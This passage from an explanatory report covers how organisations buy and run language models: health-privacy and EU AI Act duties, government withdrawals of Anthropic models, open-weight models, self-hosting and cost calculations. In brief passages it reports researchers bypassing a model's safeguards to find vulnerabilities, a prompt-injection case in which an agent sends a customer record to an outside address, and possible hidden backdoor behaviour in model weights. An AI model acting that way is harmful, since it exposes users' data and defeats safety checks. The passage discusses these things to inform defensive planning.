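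Bank regulators had already accepted by 2011 that banks could not inspect the inner workings of every model they bought. They advised banks to ask the vendor for its test results, test the product on their own data, and plan for the vendor ending support. This advice is still sensible for language models, but a bank that follows it validates one use at a time and learns little about other uses.

### Patient data

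HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires a hospital or health insurer to sign a business associate agreement with the company running an outside AI service before sending it identifiable patient data. The agreement states what the company may do with the data and obliges it to protect the data, report breaches and, where feasible, return or destroy its copies when the contract ends. The company must bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions.

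The agreement has to be with the right company. A doctor might use a note-taking application whose maker rents a model through a cloud provider. The hospital then needs an agreement with the application's maker, the maker needs one with the cloud provider, and so on for anyone else who handles the notes. An agreement with Microsoft may not cover the use of Claude models on Azure, because Anthropic processes those prompts. The agreement must also cover any prompts that the supplier keeps to look for misuse, because those copies are patient data too.

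Even with a signed agreement, HIPAA requires the hospital to assess the new system's security risks, limit access to staff who need it and record that access. For most purposes other than treatment, the hospital may share only the minimum data necessary. For example, a billing assistant that needs a diagnosis code should not receive the whole record. The US health department does not certify products as HIPAA-compliant, so a supplier that describes its product this way is giving its own opinion.

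Hospitals can avoid most of these duties by removing identifying details first. The law allows two methods: deleting 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names and most dates, or having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. This is difficult with clinical notes. A note without a name may still mention that the patient is the local mayor or has a disease found in only a few families, and deleting the dates can remove the order of events that the doctor wanted the model to summarise.

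European law treats health data as a special category. A hospital in Europe needs a specific legal ground for using this data, a contract with any company that processes it, and a written assessment of the effects if the processing is likely to put people at high risk.

### The EU's rules for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what an organisation uses AI for. High-risk uses include hiring, judging a person's creditworthiness, and some functions in medical devices and machinery. The Act puts the heaviest duties on the system's provider, usually the company that develops or sells it, but organisations that use such systems also have duties.

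Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the system. They must ensure that any input data they control suits the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them. Public bodies, and lenders that assess consumers' credit, must assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it.

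An organisation can also become a provider without meaning to. If it uses a general-purpose model to decide who gets a loan, it may have changed the system's intended purpose and taken on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment. The invented bank's summaries would be a borderline case if it lent to consumers in the EU. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human decision, but not if they profile individuals, and a summary of someone's debts and income comes close to a profile.

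These duties were to apply from August 2026 for uses such as credit and hiring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, giving organisations 16 more months for most uses. It came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first deadline. Organisations that had hurried to prepare spent money earlier than they needed to. Because those that had waited faced no penalty for it, more may wait before the December 2027 deadline.

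### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An organisation that has satisfied all its regulators can still lose access to a model because of a dispute it has no part in. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for cyber defence. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), to comply, the company had to disable both models for all its customers. Anthropic later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

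Willison (2026), a software developer, had set a program to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The program received its last reply just before 9:58 that evening and an error message at 9:59, less than five hours after the order arrived. Anthropic's own applications moved new sessions to another model. Software connected to the API received errors, and Anthropic asked customers to update that software to use other Claude models, according to 9to5Mac.

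The White House imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Officials also feared unauthorised Chinese access, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

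Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that recalling models over such flaws would halt almost all new releases. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it published specific comparisons that others could check, whereas the government's letter to the company gave no details of the concern. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process.

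*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies on June 26. The government withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the stricter classifier. Customers who used Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft, the route many security departments prefer, had to wait longer.

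The withdrawal probably did little direct damage, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. A company with a one-week security review would not yet have approved it. The order would have interrupted far more work if it had come three months after release. It also raised the question of whether employers can let foreign staff use such models, because US export law can treat giving a foreign colleague access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality.

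Later releases have also depended on the government. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) noted that a June executive order created a voluntary testing scheme without licensing. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to this but objected to it as a long-term practice.

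The administration reportedly completed its framework for such releases in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A buyer planning around a model's release date therefore cannot check the rules that may delay the release.

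### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon affected every Claude model and has lasted much longer. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that forbade the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and on February 26 Anthropic refused such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

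The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a social media post that cited no legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*). GSA removed the company from its purchasing schedule (Mondaq, *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?*). Companies must be on that schedule to qualify for FedRAMP's AI track. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

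The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

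The judges in Washington disagreed mainly about whether a supplier had to intend harm to count as a risk. The law concerns the danger that someone may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" to mean controlling something with skill, so a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She argued that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk by being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the department considers unreasonable.

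Each reading has a practical difficulty. Armed forces have good reason to avoid a system that a supplier could restrict during an operation, whatever the supplier's motives. But many software licences restrict use, and CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure which terms are safe. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

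The ruling restricts the Pentagon's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes limited risk for other contractors and says the government had used the law behind the surviving designation only once before, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* nevertheless suggest that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic entirely. A firm whose engineers use one coding tool for both military and civilian customers might find it easier to drop Anthropic than to separate the two kinds of work.

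### Chinese open-weight models

Self-hosting an open-weight model protects an organisation from a supplier that cuts off access. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The organisation's own government can still forbid it to use the model.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among its examples. The chairmen consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to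 build up American alternatives.

The companies chose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. A company that runs one on its own machines can keep its prompts from reaching China. But nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and rule out hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code in particular circumstances. This applies to American models too, but the chairmen could reasonably distrust a Chinese developer more.

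The report is a recommendation without legal force. Courts might block a wider ban. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Conditions on federal contracts may be easier to impose because the government chooses what it buys, so companies with federal customers have more reason to prepare than other companies.

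### Preparing to lose a model

An organisation cannot prevent these events, but it can decide in advance what it would use instead, depending on what it loses.

| Event | What users lose | Time to adjust | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Less than five hours | An older Claude model |
| Pentagon order, March 2026 | All Anthropic products in Pentagon systems | Up to 180 days | Another developer's model |
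| House chairmen's proposal | Chinese open-weight models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Not set | An open-weight model from elsewhere |

A second supplier should offer a model from a different developer, because buying Claude both from Anthropic and through AWS would not have helped in the first two cases. The organisation needs to approve this supplier before an emergency, since clearing a new model supplier with deep access to company data takes six to twelve months, by the estimate quoted in the previous section. That is longer than the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. The advance work includes an ATO for a federal agency and a business associate agreement for a hospital.

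Approving two suppliers for everything would double much of the review work, so it makes sense mainly for tasks that cannot stop. For other tasks, staff could wait or return to the old method, if that is still possible. Reading the invented bank's 500 weekly files by hand would take 1,000 hours, or the full working week of 25 analysts. The bank would still have those analysts soon after adopting the model, but after two years it may have moved them to other work, and a plan that relies on them would then fail.

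The organisation also needs a record of each use of a model, listing the version, the supplier, how the organisation accesses it, the data involved, any government contract it serves, and the person responsible. It can find most direct use from bills and network logs. Models inside other companies' software are harder to find, because a document search tool may call Claude without Claude appearing on the invoice. Buyers can ask software suppliers which models they use and require notice of changes. Mayer Brown (2026) advises government contractors to check their contracts for supply-chain clauses, which would help them decide which entries in the record to deal with first.

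A replacement model also needs testing before anyone relies on it, because instructions that work well with one model may give worse results with another. The bank should run its 300 loan files through the replacement and repeat the test when either model changes. Engineers can set software to switch automatically when the main model returns an error, but only to a model approved for the same data. Otherwise, during an outage, the software could send patients' notes or customers' debt records to a company that has no contract to receive them.

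## Choosing between subscriptions, cloud APIs and self-hosting

An organisation has to choose which model to use and how to access it. The table compares the four access options on factors other than price.

| | Subscription | Developer's API | Managed cloud API | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who processes prompts | Developer | Developer | Usually the cloud provider | The organisation, sometimes on rented machines |
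| Choice of models | One developer's | One developer's | Several developers' | Open-weight only |
| New versions | Usually at release | Usually at release | At release or later, depending on region | After the weights are public and engineers have installed them |
| Limit on use | Allowance or budget | Rate limit | Rate limit or reserved capacity | The machines available |
| Customisation | Instructions and connected documents | Own software, some further training | Own software, some further training | Anything the licence allows |
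| Staff needed | Administrators | Software developers | Software developers, cloud engineers | Also GPU specialists and an on-call rota |
| Hardest thing to leave | Staff habits and stored chats | Prompts tuned to one model | Links to the provider's other services | Hardware and a specialist team |

An organisation can also use an open-weight model without hosting it. *Serverless vs. self-hosted LLM inference*, a guide from Modular, which sells inference software, names Together AI and Fireworks as firms that run such models and sell access through an API. The host processes the prompts, so the customer needs a contract and a security review, as with any other supplier. However, the customer can switch hosts and keep using the same model.

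Moving an application from a cloud API to a self-hosted model is easier than it used to be. vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so engineers can make the switch with few changes to the code. They still have to retest the application's answers.

### How far open-weight models trail

Self-hosting rules out the leading closed models, so its appeal depends on how good the open-weight ones are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between the two in days. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm.

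On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. An organisation that cannot use Chinese models is therefore about three months further behind.

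The gap widens every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. An organisation that took two months to install and test it would start using it in January, about four months after Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Moonshot's own customers could use the model from October 23, 12 days before the weights were available to self-hosters.

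The research group Epoch AI estimates from its own index that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models have caught up about twice as fast in each generation of AI as in the one before. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the current generation.

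Tests with unpublished questions show a larger gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The model looked about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. It was about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which was fixed in advance and included non-public tests. Using a statistical model, CAISI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of success.

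The same pattern appears in *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from earlier in 2026. Open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that developers train on public test questions or very similar tasks, so their models do better on those tests than on unfamiliar work.

Some of the difference may come from the private tests themselves. According to the same analysis, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI also had access to most of one private benchmark's problems. Both higher estimates predate Kimi K3, the July 2026 model that K3.1 Pro is based on, so they may overstate the current lag. Even so, an organisation whose work looks nothing like a public benchmark should expect to be more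 than three months behind.

### Where the gap matters

An average score hides large differences between tasks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Opus 5.5, using scores from Artificial Analysis and Moonshot.

| Task | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows in business software | 73% | 70% | Artificial Analysis |
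| Reasoning about documents | 31% | 26% | Artificial Analysis |
| Analysing financial documents | 64.4 | 62.2 | Moonshot |
| Difficult academic questions | 52% | 61% | Artificial Analysis |
| Physics problems | 25% | 32% | Artificial Analysis |
| Scientific computing | 38.1 | 63.3 | Moonshot |

The open-weight model leads by two points on office tasks and trails by 25 on scientific computing. Moonshot assembled its figures from tests run under different conditions, so the two-point lead means little. The 25-point deficit is more convincing, partly because Moonshot had no reason to exaggerate it. Both models failed more than two-thirds of the time on reasoning about documents, which matters more to a bank choosing between them than the five-point difference in their scores.

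Claude's lead over Kimi in professional knowledge work has narrowed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of such work, which corresponds to winning about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. In October, Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 20 points on Artificial Analysis's version of the test, or about 53 per cent of comparisons.

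Closed models may still be better for very long documents. In a test cited by Mozilla, where models must find several facts hidden in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41 per cent. This difference would affect lawyers searching a large archive more than the hypothetical bank, whose loan files contain about 40,000 tokens each. CAISI also found DeepSeek V4 close to the leaders in mathematics and science but far behind on an unpublished programming test, where it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78.

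Routine work may not need the abilities of the newest models. Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the software company DevRev, said in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) that open-weight and leading closed models were almost equally accurate on business tasks. His claim rests on DevRev's own benchmark but is consistent with the office scores in the table. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will spread mainly in repetitive automation.

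Benchmark scores also don't cover the software around the model. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own combined benchmark. They still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic supplies better tools with it, such as Claude Code. A company that hosts its own model must build or buy the chat window, document search and coding tools that come with a subscription.

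### What self-hosting requires

Self-hosting first requires enough GPU memory to hold the model's weights. Engineers often store each parameter, or individual weight, in one byte, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 30 gigabytes. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) matches models to hardware on this basis. It pairs models of 24 to 32 billion parameters with one $2,000 consumer graphics card, and models of about 110 billion with two data-centre GPUs costing $30,000 in total. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, needs 16 of those GPUs.

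These figures are minimums because the server also needs memory for the text of every request in progress, and it needs more for long documents and many simultaneous users. Pan and colleagues pair one 32-gigabyte model with a 32-gigabyte card, which leaves no memory for requests.

The download page for Moonshot AI's current model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision, or one byte each. The weights alone would fill 35 of the 80-gigabyte GPUs in Pan and colleagues' study. Fewer would be needed with newer GPUs, which hold more, but the model would still occupy several servers. Smaller models are much easier to run but less capable. In September, according to Mozilla, the best model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that fitted on one GPU scored 23 points below. The three-month lag therefore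 applies only to organisations that can run the largest models.

Engineers then install serving software such as vLLM, which loads the weights, groups requests from different users so that the GPUs process them together, and returns the answers. A wrong setting can make the answers worse without producing an error message. CAISI reports that it ran DeepSeek V4 on rented Nvidia GPUs with the developer's recommended settings, then repeated a science test that DeepSeek had published and got the same result. A company can run this kind of check in its first week, before it attributes poor answers to the model.

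Once a self-hosted model is running, engineers monitor how long users wait for the first token, how fast the rest follow, and how many requests fail. They also rerun the organisation's test cases after each change to the model, the serving software or its settings. If the model supports work that cannot stop, somebody must be available at night. Limiting each person to one week on call in four requires at least four people who understand the system, which is expensive for a model that serves one small team.

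Organisations that self-host also have to plan for hardware failures. If one copy of a model runs across five servers, a failure in any of them stops it. The organisation can keep a spare server or run a second copy elsewhere. Modular also warns that starting a model takes time, because the machine has to boot and load the weights. Copying 2,800 gigabytes of weights over a link of 10 gigabits a second takes about 37 minutes, so a server that doesn't already store them is a poor emergency backup.

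Survey evidence suggests that these systems are often difficult to run. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 51 per cent of developers using open-weight models ran them in production, meaning in live use, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. The figure for closed models rose to 73 per cent at companies with more than 1,000 employees, while the figure for open-weight models stayed between 53 and 57 per cent at companies of every size.

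SlashData concludes that organisations cannot solve the problem of deploying open-weight models by spending more, since large companies have more money and specialists but do no better. That may be right, but large companies also tend to have cloud contracts that make closed models easy to deploy. Half of the developers used both open-weight and closed models, and some may have tried an open-weight model but preferred and deployed a closed one. The survey also covers open-weight models hosted by third parties, so it does not isolate self-hosting.

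According to Mozilla, 27 per cent of the developers complained about infrastructure costs, 26 per cent about security, privacy or compliance, 24 per cent about maintenance and 23 per cent about the complexity of deployment. Poor performance was the least common specific complaint, at 17 per cent. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so it had no incentive to publicise these problems.

### Security on the organisation's own machines

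An organisation that self-hosts a model does not send its prompts to a model supplier, so it avoids the questions about retention, subcontractors and human review that delayed the invented bank. Modular also tells customers that self-hosting keeps their data within their "secure environment" at all times. This is true only if the environment is secure and nothing inside it sends data out.

An agent running on a self-hosted model can still send data outside the bank. The model is as open to prompt injection as one in the cloud, so a malicious instruction could make an agent with access to customer records and the web post a record to an outside address. The bank would need the same limits on the agent's permissions whichever option it chose.

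A downloaded model needs checking before use. On the page for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the sample code for one common software library turns on an option that lets code supplied with the model run on the customer's machine. Security staff should read the supplied code before anyone runs it, or use software that does not need it. They should also test the system on a network without internet access. Lawyers need to review the model's licence, even though there is no supplier to negotiate with.

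A company that hosts its own model must also install security updates quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Serving software such as vLLM is also open source, so an attacker can study its fixes in the same way. A company that installs updates once a month could be exposed for most of that month. With an API, the supplier's engineers install the updates.

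An organisation that self-hosts also loses the evidence a supplier would have provided. Mozilla counts ready-made security audits and terms for health data among the advantages that suppliers of closed models still have. A hospital that hosts its own model has to document its access controls and logs for its own auditors, and give the logs the same protection as patient records. It also has to watch for misuse by its staff, because no developer screens the prompts.

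Self-hosting improves security only if the organisation's engineers are better at protecting the system than the cloud provider's. A large bank that already runs data centres around the clock may do this well. A small hospital with two IT staff would probably make mistakes that expose its data to more people than a cloud provider's contract would allow.

### Capacity

Suppliers limit how many requests and tokens a customer can send each minute. Suppose the hypothetical bank could send two million input tokens a minute. Reading its 500 weekly files once uses 20 million tokens in total, so it would take at least ten minutes. The agent that uses 400 million tokens would need at least three hours and twenty minutes, which is a problem if every analyst starts work at nine on Monday. The bank can spread the work over the week, run it overnight or ask for a higher limit.

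Cloud providers also sell reserved throughput. The customer pays for a fixed amount of capacity for an agreed period, used or not, and other customers' demand no longer slows its requests. A reservation does not protect against outages or the withdrawal of the model. It is also risky when the supplier releases a new version every ten weeks, so the customer should check whether the reservation can move to the next version.

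Restricting where requests are processed also limits capacity. A provider may offer a new model in only some regions, and it can often serve more requests if the customer lets it use free machines in any region. A bank that requires processing in one country therefore has fewer machines available and sometimes has to wait longer for new models. Mozilla says that 47 countries restrict foreign processing of critical work, so this affects many public bodies and regulated firms.

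A popular launch can leave a supplier unable to take new customers. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it lacked computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once Moonshot had published the weights, customers could go to other hosts or run the model themselves. Customers of a closed model can go to another host only if the developer also sells it through a cloud provider.

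A self-hosted model has no supplier rate limit, but its GPUs can process only a limited number of tokens per second, and excess requests wait in a queue. Adding capacity means buying or renting more machines. Modular lists GPU shortages, quota limits and delays in getting machines among the problems that API customers avoid. Renting GPUs does not solve all of these problems, because cloud providers also limit how many each customer can have. An organisation that expects its use to double within a year should therefore order hardware before staff notice delays.

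### Mixed arrangements

Many organisations can combine these options by placing an AI gateway between their applications and several models. This internal service receives every request and sends it to a model approved for the kind of data it contains.

Pan and colleagues describe a common design in which sensitive work runs on internal machines and the rest goes to a cloud API. The bank could process loan files internally and use an API to draft job advertisements. It should route work according to the source of the data, such as the loan system, because asking each employee to judge sensitivity makes mistakes more likely.

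Engineers can also divide work by volume. Internal machines handle the steady daily load, and an API takes the overflow at busy times. This keeps the expensive machines occupied, but it works only for data that is allowed to leave the organisation. If the bank's loan files must stay inside, the bank needs enough machines for the busiest Monday, or its analysts have to wait.

A third approach is to use a small model for easy requests and a leading one for hard ones. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, compared using leading models for every task to "chartering a jet to cross the street", according to Gillin. The difficulty is recognising which requests are hard. A small model can answer a difficult question confidently and wrongly, and software that sends requests to the leading model only when they fail will miss the error. Choosing the model by type of task is safer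 because staff can test the small model on each task before relying on it.

Developers have adopted open-weight models quickly where switching is easy. Gillin reports that these models' share of the tokens passing through the AI gateway of Vercel, a web hosting company, rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. This figure does not measure how many large organisations run their own models, because Vercel's customers are largely software developers and many requests through such services go to models that somebody else hosts.

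With a mixed arrangement, the bank would also have to approve, test and monitor at least two models, and an analyst might get different answers to the same question from different models. In return, the bank would have a tested substitute if it lost access to one of them.

### Conditions that favour each route

A subscription suits staff whose work varies from day to day and who need a finished application more than a link to company systems. The organisation needs few engineers and can start with one department. A subscription is a poor choice when the organisation needs to process thousands of files automatically, or when its rules require controls that the application lacks.

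The developer's own API suits organisations that build software and want new features as soon as the developer releases them. A large organisation can usually avoid the long review of a new supplier by using a managed cloud API, if its existing cloud provider offers the same model on acceptable terms. Managed cloud APIs also let engineers try models from several developers under similar controls.

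Self-hosting makes most sense where no outside company may process the data, or where the system must work without an internet connection, as on a ship. It also suits organisations that need a model to stay the same for years. Bank validators could keep the exact version they tested, whereas API suppliers eventually retire old models. The best candidate is a narrow, steady task, particularly if a small model passes the organisation's tests and its engineers already run similar machines. Further training on the organisation's own records may improve the model. Modular says that models trained this way can beat closed ones in fields such as law and medicine, but it gives no figures.

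The relevant comparison for a self-hosted model is with the best closed model the organisation's rules allow, which may not be the best one on sale. The invented bank's rule against retention keeps it on Opus 4.8 unless it gets an exemption. No closed model before the Fable 5 series had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon Ergo on the index that Raschka used, so both score higher than Opus 4.8. If either also omitted fewer debts than Opus 4.8 from the bank's 300 test files, self-hosting it would give the analysts a better model than they have now, provided the bank could find the engineers to run it.

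## Calculating when self-hosting is cheaper

A company that self-hosts a model buys GPUs upfront instead of paying for every token. This saves money if the avoided token charges exceed the purchase price before the GPUs become obsolete. The payback time depends heavily on the inputs, and in one 2025 paper it ranges from nine days to nearly six years.

### The break-even formula

The break-even point is the time at which self-hosting has cost the same as buying access:

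months to break even = hardware cost ÷ (monthly API bill avoided − monthly running cost)

The running cost includes electricity, maintenance and staff. Suppose a company spends $60,000 on hardware, avoids an API bill of $6,000 a month and pays $1,000 a month to run the machines. It saves $5,000 a month and breaks even after a year. If the machines cost $5,000 a month to run, the company saves only $1,000 a month and takes five years to break even. If they cost $6,000 a month or more, it never breaks even.

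A company that rents GPUs has no purchase cost to recover, so it can compare the rent and running costs with the API bill for the same month. Rents vary widely between providers. IntuitionLabs' *Hosted AI APIs vs Self-Hosted Models* (2026) lists Nvidia's H100 GPU at $2.69 an hour from one specialist provider and about $12.29 on Microsoft Azure. IntuitionLabs sells private hosting.

### A 2025 estimate

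In September 2025 Pan and colleagues applied the formula to nine open-weight models and five commercial APIs.

| Size of open-weight model | Hardware cost | Months to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Small (24–32 billion parameters) | $2,000 | 0.3–3 |
| Medium (70–120 billion) | $15,000–30,000 | 2.3–34 |
| Large (235 billion–1 trillion) | $60,000–240,000 | 4.3–69.3 |

The shortest time in each row comes from a comparison with Claude 4 Opus, which then cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The longest comes from a comparison with GPT-5, which cost $1.25 and $10. Much of the range therefore reflects which API the company would otherwise have bought.

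One of the medium models is gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Pan and colleagues run it on two A100 GPUs, an older Nvidia chip, at $15,000 each. They assume that the pair produces 220 tokens a second throughout working hours, or 139.4 million tokens a month. They price a third of those tokens as input, at GPT-5's rate of $1.25 per million, and two-thirds as output, at $10 per million, so GPT-5 would cost about $987 a month. Electricity for the two GPUs costs about $21 a month. The company therefore saves $966 a month and recovers the $30,000 it spent on GPUs in 31 months.

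Small changes to these assumptions have large effects. In the table below, the hardware and the power bill stay the same.

| Assumption | API bill avoided each month | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | $987 | 31 months |
| Two-thirds of tokens are input | $581 | 54 months |
| GPUs produce a quarter as many tokens | $247 | 133 months |
| Company would have bought gpt-oss-120B from a cloud provider | $63 | 60 years |

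The second row corrects an apparent mistake. Pan and colleagues describe a 2:1 ratio of input to output as typical of real work, but their equation gives output the larger share. Output costs eight times as much as input on GPT-5, so the apparent mistake makes self-hosting look cheaper by comparison than it should. The third row allows for GPUs that are often idle, which the paper leaves out.

The last row uses a late-2026 price. According to modelcompare.dev, Amazon Bedrock sells gpt-oss-120B for 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. A company satisfied with this model does not need GPT-5, so its alternative to self-hosting is to buy the same model from a provider. At this volume, the company would spend $30,000 on self-hosting to avoid a bill of $63 a month.

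Pan and colleagues leave staff costs to future research. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $275,000 a year, or about $22,900 a month, for a specialist GPU engineer, including overheads. The median pay of a systems administrator is $96,800 a year, or about $8,070 a month, according to US government figures. Even at the administrator's pay, less than an hour of work a day on the system would cancel out the $966 saving.

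The paper's capacity figures also don't quite match its text, which describes 160 working hours a month. At 220 tokens a second, producing 139.4 million tokens takes 176 hours. The paper also gives different payback times for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30.9 and 28.2 months, although their listed prices are the same. These errors matter much less than leaving staff out of the calculation.

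The advice for small businesses is more misleading. Pan and colleagues tell firms using fewer than 10 million tokens a month that a $2,000 graphics card can pay for itself within three months. They assume the card replaces around 100 million tokens of API use a month. A firm that used 10 million would save about $71 a month on GPT-5, even with the paper's generous weighting. After paying $15 a month for electricity, it would need three years to recover the price of the card.

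The paper also describes 50 million tokens a month as an "extreme" volume, but at $10 per million, that costs only $500. The invented bank's agent would use eight times as many tokens every week.

### How busy the GPUs are

The number of requests affects self-hosting costs because a GPU costs the same per hour whether it is working or idle. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, expresses the cost as follows:

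cost per million output tokens = hourly GPU price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × output tokens per second)

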